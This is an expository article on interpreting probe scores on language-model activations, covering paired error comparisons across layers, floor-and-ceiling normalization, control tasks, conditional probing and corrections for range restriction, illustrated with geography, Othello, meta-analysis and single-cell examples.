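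Squared error may also not measure what a researcher cares about. A degree of longitude covers about 111 kilometers at the equator and half that at 60 degrees north, so a layer could have a lower error in degrees and a higher one in kilometers. *More than Correlation* also trained probes with the GeoDist loss, which is meant to capture the geometry of the world as well as the coordinate values, and these probes also had low error on new places. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that an error of 500 kilometers matters much more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. They therefore also report a proximity error. For each place, this is the fraction of places predicted to be closer to its true location than its own prediction is. Averaged over countries, the proximity error was 0.071 for both the smallest and the largest Llama-2 model, even though R² on the world places rose from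 0.881 to 0.911. Averaged over types of place, it fell slightly, from 0.120 to 0.113.

The ranking of layers also depends on the list of names. The world list leans toward English-speaking countries, and Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that it includes far more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country. Suppose layer $a$ has a mean squared error of 10 on British places and 50 elsewhere, and layer $b$ has 20 and 30. If 80% of the list is British, the averages are 18 and 22, so layer $a$ is better. If 20% is British, they are 42 and 28, so layer $b$ is better. Each ranking is correct for its own list, so a claim about which layer is best should come with a description of the names.

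### How sure to be about a gap

Gurnee and Tegmark's table gives no margins of error for its scores. Adding one to each score would help less than it seems to when comparing layers, because scores on the same names tend to err in the same direction. A village that rarely appears in the model's training data is hard to locate from any layer. If the held-out sample happens to include many such villages, the scores will fall at every layer, but the differences between them may barely change.

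The remedy is to compute the difference separately for each held-out name and then ask how much those differences vary. For name $i$, let

$$d_i = (\text{error at layer } a)^2 - (\text{error at layer } b)^2.$$

The average of the $d_i$ is the gap in mean squared error, and dividing it by $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ gives the gap in R². If the names are independent, the standard error of the average is $s_d/\sqrt{m}$, where

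$$s_d^2 = s_a^2 + s_b^2 - 2\rho\, s_a s_b.$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations of the squared errors at the two layers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Treating the two scores as independent leaves out the last term, which can be most of the total.

For example, take 8,000 held-out places whose latitudes have a variance of 1,000. The mean squared errors at the two layers are 106 and 100, so R² is 0.894 and 0.900. Suppose that the squared errors have a standard deviation of 300 at each layer and a correlation of 0.9:

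| | Scores treated as independent | Paired by place |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap in squared error | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Gap of 6, in standard errors | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 95% interval for the gap in R² | −0.003 to 0.015 | 0.003 to 0.009 |

Both columns use the same data, but only the paired calculation shows that layer $b$ is better. Separate error bars for the two layers would overlap heavily, and a reader could easily conclude that there was no real difference.

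Dufour's significance test compares the R² values of two nested models, in which one model's inputs include all of the other's. It divides the gap between the two values by the share of variance the larger model leaves unexplained, and adjusts for the number of examples and coefficients. The test doesn't solve the problem because layers aren't nested in this sense. A probe at layer 20 receives only the running sum of the layers' outputs, so it can't simply leave out what was added after layer 5.

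A bootstrap is a convenient alternative. The analyst draws a new sample of held-out names with replacement, computes both layers' R² on that sample, records the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the names fall into groups, the analyst should draw whole groups. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, kept all the New York locations in one complex, such as a university or an airport, on the same side of the split between training and test names, and did the same for works by one creator. Errors within such a group probably resemble one another, so drawing single names would make the interval too narrow.

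The interval also treats the two probes as fixed. Another training sample would give somewhat different probes, and refitting them on several samples shows how much this affects the comparison. When an analyst picks the best of several dozen layers and many have nearly the same error, the highest score is partly due to chance and will tend to be too high. The analyst can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of held-out names and reporting its score on another.

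## Scoring a probe between a floor and a ceiling

When two layers predict the same held-out names, the one with the higher R² has the smaller error, but its score may still not be good. Many names contain clues to the answer. Someone who reads "Iowa's Dallas County" can place it roughly on a map without a language model's activations. Garg therefore judges every score against a floor and a ceiling.

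### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Call the target $T$. The analyst declares some restricted information $O$, such as the spelling of a name, and the full information $I$, which is everything the model receives and includes $O$. The best prediction of $T$ from $O$, in squared error, is the average of $T$ among examples that share the same $O$. What remains is the variance of $T$ within those groups. The highest R² that each kind of information allows is therefore

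$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

Extra information can't increase the average remaining variance, so the ceiling is at least as high as the floor. The difference between them is the headroom, and Garg's normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

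$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

With a floor of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9, a probe that scores 0.75 recovers half of the headroom.

A probe can score below the floor, for example because the layer has discarded some of the simple clues. The activations may still contain information about the target beyond the simple clues. No probe can score above the ceiling, because the network computes its activations from the input, and a predictor that reads the activations can't beat the best predictor that reads the input.

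### How headroom disappears

Suppose that the target depends on $O$ and on a hidden variable $Z$ that the model has to infer from further evidence $X$, so that $I$ consists of $O$ and $X$. An identity in Garg's appendix amounts to

$$\text{headroom} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[T \mid I] - \mathbb{E}[T \mid O])^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The numerator is the average squared difference between the best prediction from $O$ alone and the best prediction from $O$ and $X$ together. If adding $X$ hardly changes the prediction, there is little headroom.

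This can happen because the target barely depends on $Z$, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. Let $L(O)$ be the most that the target can change per unit of $Z$. Then

$$\text{headroom} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},$$

and as $L$ shrinks, the floor rises toward the ceiling. Even perfect knowledge of $Z$ would not help much.

It can also happen because the evidence reveals little about $Z$, which is weak identification. If $M$ is the most that the target can vary over all values of $Z$, then

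$$\text{headroom} \le \frac{M^2\,\mathrm{MI}(X; Z \mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)},$$

where MI is the mutual information, a measure of how much $X$ reveals about $Z$ to someone who already has $O$. Here the ceiling falls toward the floor. The target may depend heavily on $Z$, but nobody can work out $Z$ from the data.

### A model that combines studies

Garg tested the method on a meta-analysis task, which combines many studies of one effect. Numerical integration gives the exact floor and ceiling for this task. Study $i$ reports an estimate $x_i$ and a sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, which is large for small or noisy studies. The true effects also differ from study to study, with a variance $\tau^2$ that no study reports. Study $i$ should get the weight $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, and the sum of the weights, $S_1$, is the total precision of the evidence.

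The hidden $\tau^2$ can change $S_1$ a great deal. For two studies with sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.4, a $\tau^2$ of 0 gives weights of 10 and 2.5, so $S_1$ is 12.5. If $\tau^2$ is 0.5, the weights are about 1.7 and 1.1, and $S_1$ is only about 2.8.

Garg trained small transformers, the largest with 794,000 parameters, to predict the overall effect from 32 studies. The models received the estimates and the logarithms of the sampling variances, but not $\tau^2$. Garg used probes to predict $\log S_1$ and, separately, $\tau^2$ from the activations. The restricted information included only the sampling variances, so the headroom for $\log S_1$ measures how much a model could gain by inferring $\tau^2$ from the spread of the estimates.

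The trained models then met unfamiliar data with smaller, noisier studies. Sampling variance made up 31% of a study's total variance in the median case before this shift, and 71% after it. For the largest model, averaged over five training runs, the results were:

| | $\log S_1$, familiar data | $\log S_1$, shifted data | $\tau^2$, familiar data | $\tau^2$, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw R² | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
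| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Share recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

After the shift, the ceilings fell about as much as the raw scores did. The probes recovered roughly the same share of what the data allowed, since the rise from 0.78 to 0.82 is smaller than the variation between training runs. Most of the lost headroom for $\log S_1$ came from the lower ceiling, so weak identification was the main cause. Garg concludes that the shift removed information from the data without damaging the model's representation, although the raw scores alone suggest damage.

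This conclusion seems right for what the probes measured, but the model's squared error still rose twelvefold. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because noisier studies make the effect harder to estimate. Garg also compared the model with an oracle that is given the true $\tau^2$. The model's error was 1.03 times the oracle's on familiar data and 2.1 times on shifted data. Lacking the true $\tau^2$ can't explain much of that gap, since a formula with $\tau^2$ fixed at 0.75, the middle of the new range, would have an error only a few percent above the oracle's. So the model probably used the shifted inputs poorly in some way that the probes for $\log S_1$ and $\tau^2$ did not detect.

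### The same method on gene data

Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. The counts vary partly because the machine reads more molecules from some cells than from others (the sequencing depth), and partly because cells really differ in how active a gene is (overdispersion). The variation from depth corresponds to a study's sampling variance, and overdispersion to $\tau^2$.

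In simulated genes, Garg weakened the two sources of headroom separately, by discarding some of the counts available as evidence or by making the target depend less on overdispersion. Headroom was large only when the evidence was good and the target depended strongly on overdispersion.

Garg ran the same analysis on scGPT, a model trained on real single-cell data, using four datasets. The target was a gene's precision, the counterpart of $\log S_1$, and the floor predictor used only sequencing depth. A real gene's true overdispersion is unknown, so Garg estimated it from half of the cells and gave the other half to scGPT and to the floor and ceiling predictors. Otherwise the ceiling predictor could have recomputed the target from its own inputs.

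| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | scGPT's raw R² | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 40k breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 40k lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Most of the difference between the scores of 0.81 and 0.57 comes from the floors. Depth alone predicts the target well in the 10k dataset and poorly in the 20k one, and scGPT recovers a little over half of the headroom in both. These shares may be somewhat low, because the scGPT probes used activations compressed to 64 principal components, while the floor and ceiling predictors had all of their features. The compression may have removed some of the information in the activations.

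### Four language-model studies against the text alone

Garg also computed floors from the text itself for four well-known probing studies of language models. For place names, the predictor counts every sequence of two to four characters in the name and learns from the same training names as the original probe. The ceiling is hard to compute because locating a town from its name requires outside knowledge, so Garg set it to 1.

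For Gurnee and Tegmark's six lists, the floors and the shares recovered by their published Llama-2 probes were:

| Names | Floor | Share recovered, 7B | Share recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
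| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling alone predicts location surprisingly well, but the world and US probes still do much better. For New York, the smallest model's probe scores below the floor, and the largest model's score of 0.36 is inside the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form maps of a city, but the New York scores can't distinguish such maps from better use of borough names and numbers in the text.

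The second study concerns Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other color. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues probed a transformer trained on Othello move sequences and reported that it represents the board. Garg's floor uses who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignores every flip. It classifies squares as black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80. Garg's linear probe reaches only 0.74, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. A nonlinear probe reaches 0.89, or 45% of the headroom. When the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, the linear probe reaches 0.99, or 92% of the headroom. The results with these relative labels, which Neel Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore support the claim that the model represents the board much better.

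Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true. Wording alone barely predicts truth on most of their datasets, but it does so with 97% to 99% accuracy on two datasets of number comparisons, so high probe scores on those two are weak evidence for their claim. Transfer between datasets is a better test. A wording classifier trained on the number comparisons has 49% accuracy on Spanish-to-English translations, which is about chance, while the published probes reach 97%.

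The fourth study, by Chen and colleagues in 2024, used probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. Probes were 94% to 98% accurate on activations taken after a question about the user, and 91% to 96% accurate on those taken at the end of the user's message. But a classifier given only the words of the conversation was 92% to 98% accurate. Language models had written the conversations by playing users with those attributes, so the text contained many clues. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

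### Control tasks

An older way to put a probe's score in context is to test how well the probe learns random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They subtracted accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity.

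A linear probe and a small neural network had almost the same accuracy on parts of speech, 97.2% and 97.3%. But the neural network got 92.8% on the random tags and the linear probe only 71.2%, so the linear probe was far more selective.

Control tasks can also reverse the order of layers. Hewitt and Liang probed two layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
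|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. This is likely because probes can identify the word more easily from layer 1 and use it as a shortcut. The two measures can rank the layers differently because each layer has its own baseline, whereas Garg's floor depends on the data and is the same for every layer.

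Some researchers use an untrained network as the baseline. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) compares probes on Mistral-7B with probes on a copy with random parameters. This baseline could also change the ranking of layers if each layer is compared with its own random counterpart. An untrained network still passes on a lot of information about its input. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, probes on an untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy, only slightly below probes on ELMo's second layer.

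The control task assumes that success on random tags comes from the probe, not the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, after a probe that seemed selective by other tests reached 74.48% on a random task. A control also tests only the specific question it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one control to test whether a probe merely detects where in a chain of reasoning a state occurs, and another to test whether it separates successes from failures at the same position.

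For regression, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) defines "probe error reduction" as one minus the probe's error divided by its error on shuffled targets. The formula resembles Garg's with the ceiling set to 1, which reduces to

$$U = 1 - \frac{1 - R^2}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

or the proportion of the floor predictor's squared error that the probe removes. But shuffled targets make a very low floor. A probe can do no better on them than guess the average, so in squared error the measure is close to an ordinary R², and it would not reveal that spelling predicts location.

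### Conditional probing

A layer might discard everything that simple clues predict and keep only what they miss. It could then score below the floor and still add something. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by giving the clues to both sides of the comparison. They train one probe on a baseline $B$ and another on $B$ together with the activations $H$. For squared error, the quantity they measure becomes

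$$\text{conditional gain} = R^2_{B,H} - R^2_B.$$

The baseline was the network's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context. In ELMo, layer 1 had an advantage of 0.04 bits over layer 2 on broad parts of speech when each layer was compared with the embeddings separately. The advantage fell to 0.02 bits when the probes on both layers also received the embeddings. In RoBERTa, a newer model, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in later layers, but the part that the embeddings didn't already contain persisted.

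Garg ran conditional probing on the meta-analysis models, using linear predictors throughout and the sampling variances as the baseline. For $\log S_1$, the gain fell from 0.58 on familiar data to 0.31 on shifted data, which looks as if the model had lost half of what it knew. But the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain is the share recovered times the headroom:

$$0.95 \times 0.62 \approx 0.59, \qquad 0.95 \times 0.33 \approx 0.31.$$

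The share was 0.95 both times, so the shrinking headroom accounts for the whole drop. Conditional probing has no ceiling, so on its own it can't distinguish a worse representation from less informative data.

The two methods can be combined by dividing the conditional gain by the headroom, which gives a share that doesn't penalize a layer for discarding simple clues. For the linear black-and-white Othello probe, adding the activations to the disc placements lowered accuracy by 0.001, which confirms that the probe found nothing new. The same check would be useful for New York names, because we can't tell from a score below the spelling floor whether the activations add anything to spelling.

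### Noise ceilings in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long divided scores by a ceiling, because brain recordings are noisy. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) explains that a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and recorded responses could mean an excellent model of a noisy recording or a poor model of a clean one. Researchers can find out which by repeating a stimulus. If a neuron responds differently to each repetition of the same sound, no model that predicts responses from the sound can explain all of the variation. Researchers use the agreement between repetitions to estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling. A recent imaging study, *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, estimates it from three responses to each picture.

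Garg's ceiling has a different cause: the input doesn't fully determine the target. A town's latitude has negligible measurement noise, but a name like "Springfield" can refer to more than one town. Repeating the measurement therefore wouldn't help to estimate the ceiling.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether to report normalized scores, a practice that Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) call "controversial" in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*. An accuracy of 0.1 under a ceiling of 0.2 gives the same normalized score as 0.4 under a ceiling of 0.8, although the effects differ greatly in size and statistical significance. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues recommend reporting the raw accuracy and the ceiling side by side. The same advice applies to probes, and Garg recommends reporting the floor, the ceiling and the share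 alongside the raw score.

### Normalizing does not reorder layers

If two layers of a model receive the same examples and their probes predict the same target, the floor and ceiling are the same for both. Subtracting their normalized scores gives

$$U_b - U_a = \frac{R^2_b - R^2_a}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the layer with the higher R² also has the higher share. Normalizing only shifts and stretches the vertical axis, so the curve across layers keeps its shape. The same is true for checkpoints, and for architectures that receive the same input.

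With a floor of 0.61 and a ceiling of 1, three layers that score 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85 have shares of −0.28, 0.23 and 0.62. The step from the first layer to the second is a third larger than the step from the second to the third, as it is in the raw scores. But more than half of the first step is below the floor, and an analyst who saw only the raw scores might take all of it as evidence that the model is adding knowledge of geography. The reference points can therefore change what a rise means, although they can't change which layer is best.

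The conditional version can rank layers differently. Suppose the floor is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.90. Layer $a$ scores 0.70 alone and 0.75 with the simple clues added, while layer $b$ scores 0.65 alone and 0.80 with them. Layer $a$ has the higher R² alone, but layer $b$ adds more information that the clues lack. The two scores measure different things, so anyone comparing layers should state which one they used.

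When the data differ, even the ordinary normalized score can rank results differently from R². The smallest Llama-2 model has a higher R² on world places than on songs, films and books (0.88 against 0.79), but its normalized score, the share of the headroom recovered, is lower (0.70 against 0.75). On historical figures its R² is also 0.79, but its normalized score is only 0.46. Normalizing is therefore most useful for comparisons across datasets, where there is no shared target to justify comparing the raw scores.

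### Choosing the floor and estimating the ceiling

The analyst decides what counts as a simple clue, and the result can depend heavily on that decision. Garg tried three floors for the black, white and empty labels in Othello, each with more information than the one before:

| Information available to the floor predictor | Floor accuracy | Nonlinear probe's share | Linear probe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
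| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Also who placed each disc and when | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

An author who wanted to defend the linear probe could report only the first row. The choice of floor matters less in other cases. When Garg probed a chemistry model for one molecular energy, four increasingly detailed floors gave shares between 0.69 and 0.71. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several nested floors when there is no obvious choice.

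Other recent papers use various text baselines. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes with four, including sequences of characters, sequences of words and simple statistics such as text length. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses the best of several text classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes sentence embeddings, which come from another trained network. Beating sentence embeddings differs from beating a count of words, so a normalized score means little without a description of its floor.

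The text floors also don't quite fit Garg's definitions. A name's spelling is the whole input, so in principle $O$ and $I$ contain the same information and the headroom is zero. Garg acknowledges this and treats the text floor as what a predictor can learn from the probe's training examples. That floor depends on the number of examples and the kind of predictor. With enough labeled names, a simple lookup table could locate most places, and the floor would approach the ceiling. The place-name comparison is also slightly biased against the probes, because the floor predictor could be the best of several linear and nonlinear methods, while the published probes were all linear.

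Setting the ceiling to 1 is a bigger problem for comparisons. It makes a positive share smaller, which is a reasonable precaution when the claim is that a probe beats the text. But it also removes the correction that mattered most in the meta-analysis. With a ceiling of 1, the shares for $\log S_1$ would have been 0.64 on familiar data and 0.34 on shifted data, so the representation would again have seemed to get much worse. The shares for the six lists of names correct for different floors but not for different ceilings, so part of the difference between two lists could come from how many ambiguous names each contains.

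An estimated ceiling can err in the opposite direction. If the predictor used to estimate it is too weak, the ceiling is too low and the share too high. On familiar data, the exact ceiling for $\log S_1$ is 0.82, but a linear predictor gives an estimate of only 0.63. The share recovered is 0.78 with the exact ceiling and 0.95 with the linear one, for nearly the same raw score. Both can be useful, since the linear version compares the activations with what a linear predictor can get from the input, but the 0.95 doesn't mean that the model captured almost everything in the data. An underestimated floor also inflates the share, as long as the probe scores below the ceiling.

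Brain researchers have had the same problem. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* sets a minimum of 0.3 on its estimated ceilings, because some corrected correlations would otherwise have exceeded 1. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* gives a lower and an upper estimate of the ceiling, which would also suit probing studies.

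Errors matter most when the headroom is small, since the formula divides by it. In the study of user attributes, the floor for education was 0.97, leaving a headroom of 0.03, so a change of 0.01 in a probe's accuracy changes its share by about 0.33. One published probe gets a share of −1.17 even though its accuracy is 0.93. In such cases Garg compares the raw scores with the floor directly.

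## Comparisons where the range of the target changes

Two papers can both report an R² for latitude even though the variance of latitude, which R² divides by, differs greatly between their datasets. Before comparing two scores, a reader should check whether the researchers chose different lists of items, whether they filtered one list differently for each model, and whether the target is something the model itself produces, such as its confidence. Any of these can change the target's variance, and therefore R², even when the activations are equally informative.

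### Range restriction

Psychologists know this problem from hiring. An employer tests all the applicants, hires those with the highest scores, and later measures how well they do the job. The employer can calculate the correlation between test scores and job performance only for the people hired. Because their test scores are similar, the correlation is usually lower than it would have been among all applicants. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people it admitted.

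*Standard Errors of Correlations Adjusted for Incidental Selection* (Allen and Dunbar) credits the standard correction formulas to the statistician Karl Pearson, who published them in 1903. Robert Thorndike later made them familiar to personnel psychologists. He wrote in 1949 that the influence of selection "becomes a very substantial matter where a high standard of selectivity exists" (quoted in Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*).

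The same thing can happen to a probe. Suppose that one number in a layer's activations, $z$, equals a place's latitude plus noise, and that the noise is unrelated to latitude and equally large everywhere. Let $v$ be the variance of latitude in the sample, and let $s$ be the precision, which is one divided by the variance of the noise. The best linear probe then has

$$R^2 = \frac{v}{v + 1/s} = \frac{vs}{1 + vs}.$$

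(The formula also holds when the information is spread over thousands of activations. If they equal $a\,y$ plus noise, where $y$ is latitude, $a$ is a vector and the noise has covariance $\Sigma$, then $s = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a$.)

Let $s$ be 0.09, which makes the standard deviation of the noise about 3.3 degrees. For the same layer and noise, R² is 9/10 = 0.90 if the places have a standard deviation of 10 degrees ($v$ = 100), but 0.09/1.09 = 0.08 if they have a standard deviation of 1 degree ($v$ = 1).

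Thorndike's Case II formula recovers the first score from the second. It covers selection on one of the two correlated variables. In the notation of personnel research, and equivalent to the version in Quantargo's *range.correction*, a page of software documentation, it is

$$r_{\text{wide}} = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2/u^2}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the narrow sample and $u$ is the narrow standard deviation divided by the wide one. Here $r$ is √0.0826 = 0.287 and $u$ is 0.1. The formula gives 0.949, and squaring that gives 0.90.

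The recovery is exact because the example meets all of the formula's assumptions:

- Selection acted on latitude itself, the variable whose standard deviations go into $u$.
- The activations follow latitude along a straight line, over the whole of the wide range.
- The noise is equally large at every latitude.
- The analyst knows the standard deviation of latitude in the wide sample.

Real data seldom meet all four conditions. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* reports that corrected correlations are still less biased than uncorrected ones under many violations of linearity and equal noise. *Skew and kurtosis distort range restriction adjustments* makes the more cautious claim that earlier tests supported the formulas at least in limited circumstances.

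A strong correction also magnifies small errors. With $u$ at 0.1, narrow-sample R² values of 0.01 and 0.02 become 0.50 and 0.67, so a difference of 0.01 that could easily be sampling noise grows to 0.17.

### World places and New York places

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on the largest Llama-2 model scored far lower on New York City places than on world places. New York spans less than half a degree of latitude, so range restriction is an obvious possible explanation. The table shows a test of this explanation that uses rough guesses for the spread of each list and treats the published scores as if they were for latitude alone. The fourth column gives the R² each list would have if the precision were the same as for the world places.

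| Places | Guessed standard deviation | Published R² | R² at the world's precision | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 20° | 0.911 | 0.911 | 6.0° |
| United States | 5° | 0.864 | 0.39 | 1.8° |
| New York City | 0.1° | 0.359 | 0.0003 | 0.08° |

If these guesses are right, range restriction alone would have reduced the New York score to almost zero. The actual score is 0.359, so the probe must be using finer information than a blurred world map would provide. Some of that information may come from the names, since spelling alone gives a score of 0.33. Thorndike's formula fails badly here because the precision isn't constant. With $u$ at 0.005, it gives a corrected New York score of 0.99996.

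Fame has the opposite effect. Gurnee and Tegmark expected New York to score worst because most of its entries are obscure. They used page views to filter obscure places out of the world list, but took the New York list from a city database of schools, churches, public housing and other points of interest. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects differences in range, fame and the clues that names contain, and a correction for range can't separate them.

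Their proximity error doesn't separate them either. It was 0.071 for the world and 0.262 for New York, and random guessing would give 0.5. This measure has no units, but it depends on range. If the places are closer together but the noise is the same, more of the other places' predictions land nearer to the target, and the proximity error rises toward 0.5. (When Gurnee and Tegmark left a borough out of training, the error on that borough was 0.433, so much of what the New York probe learned did not transfer between boroughs.) A fairer test of whether the model knows New York unusually badly would compare New York with cities of similar size, using equally well-known places.

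### The dispute over correction

Psychologists disagree about how often to correct for range restriction. Much of the evidence on hiring tests comes from concurrent studies, in which researchers test current employees and compare the results with their job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, examined five common ways of estimating how much the range had narrowed and concluded that all five often lead to "substantial overcorrection". Their revised average validity estimates were 0.10 to 0.20 lower for many selection methods, and structured interviews ranked highest.

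The corrected correlation depends heavily on $u$. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) traces the controversy to a 1983 analysis by John Hunter, who used a $u$ of 0.67 based on the spread of test scores in the whole US workforce. Sackett and his coauthors think that $u$ is usually 0.90 or higher in concurrent studies. Under the Case II formula, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36 with Hunter's value and 0.28 with a value of 0.90. Hunter's value therefore doubles R², while a value of 0.90 raises it by about a fifth.

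Sackett and his coauthors expect little range restriction because the employers usually hired people on some basis other than the test under study. Selection then narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that they correlate with that other basis. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, object that this correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.90, that employers who hire 30% of applicants or fewer are not extreme cases, and that the method Sackett's group used to estimate restriction understates it.

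Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) reply in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they do support correction when the analyst has the information for it. They were concerned about reviews that combine many studies, because the original reports often don't explain how the employees were chosen. They argue that leaving a small restriction uncorrected introduces little error. Oh and colleagues respond in their commentary that a study of employees never contains the applicants' standard deviation, and that a missing number is not evidence of no restriction. They would estimate the standard deviation from national norms, reduced somewhat because applicants for one job vary less than the workforce does.

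*Hocus pocus and hydraulics functions* asks the underlying question: "what is the unrestricted population?" For Hunter's data, the whole workforce was a reasonable answer. As Cucina and Hayes explain, state unemployment offices used the test to advise job seekers, who probably resembled that workforce. An employer choosing among applicants for one job would need a different answer.

Correcting probe scores calls for more caution than either side shows. Researchers did not select the New York places from the world list, so that list isn't equivalent to an applicant pool, and a different list would give a different correction. The disputed values of $u$, 0.67 and 0.90, also represent only mild restriction. At $u = 0.005$, the formula would turn even an R² of 0.01 into more than 0.99.

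Employers can't observe the work of people they never hired, but interpretability researchers with access to a model can run more names through it. If two teams used lists with different ranges, they should score both models on one list. If they can't, they could at least report corrected scores for several plausible values of $u$ to show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of $u$.

### Keeping only correct answers

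The range of the target can differ between models even when researchers start from the same list of questions. For example, researchers studying how models store facts might, for each model, keep only the questions it answers correctly. Each model then has its own sample.

For example, suppose we probe two models for the years in which historical figures died, and for each model keep only the people whose year of death it gives correctly. The small model's sample is mostly recent people, while the large model's also includes ancient ones. The years of death have a standard deviation of 50 years in the small model's sample and 200 in the large model's. If the probes have a typical error of 40 years on both samples, R² is 1 − 40²/50² = 0.36 for the small model and 1 − 40²/200² = 0.96 for the large one. The large model seems to represent time far better, although the errors are the same size.

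Thorndike's Case II doesn't fit this situation because people were selected on a third variable, the model's knowledge, which is related to year of death, and not on the year itself. *Indirect Selection*, a chapter of an online book, treats this kind of restriction separately. The direction of the bias is hard to predict because the filter may also remove the names on which the probe would have made its largest errors, which would raise R². The simplest remedy is to score every model on all the questions. Researchers who need the filter can use the questions that all the models answered correctly, although one weak model could reduce that set to a few easy facts.

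A model can also supply some of the data it is tested on without changing the target's variance. *LUMOS* (2026) trains probes to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, using one of each per question. The incorrect answer is one of the model's own mistakes if it made any, and otherwise a random choice from the remaining options. Half the labels are therefore "correct" for every model, and their variance is always 0.25. But a strong model's mistakes may be more plausible than a weak model's, and so harder to distinguish from correct answers. A difference between two models' probe scores could therefore partly reflect how plausible their wrong answers were.

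### Targets that the model produces

Sometimes the whole target comes from the model, such as its confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any next token. Early in training, a model might have nearly the same low confidence on every token, with a variance of 0.001. Later, its confidence might range from almost 0 to almost 1, with a variance of 0.08. A probe with a mean squared error of 0.0009 at both checkpoints would go from an R² of 0.10 to 0.99 without becoming more accurate.

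The same problem can arise when comparing architectures. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* takes an internal state from a run in which a model reasons step by step and inserts it into a run in which the model answers directly. A probe then predicts whether the insertion recovers the answer, which it does for 17% of states in a Llama model and 28% in a Qwen model. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.14 for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen. A mean squared error of 0.10 would therefore give an R² of 0.29 for Llama and 0.50 for Qwen. The researchers avoid this by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure and doesn't depend on how common successes are.

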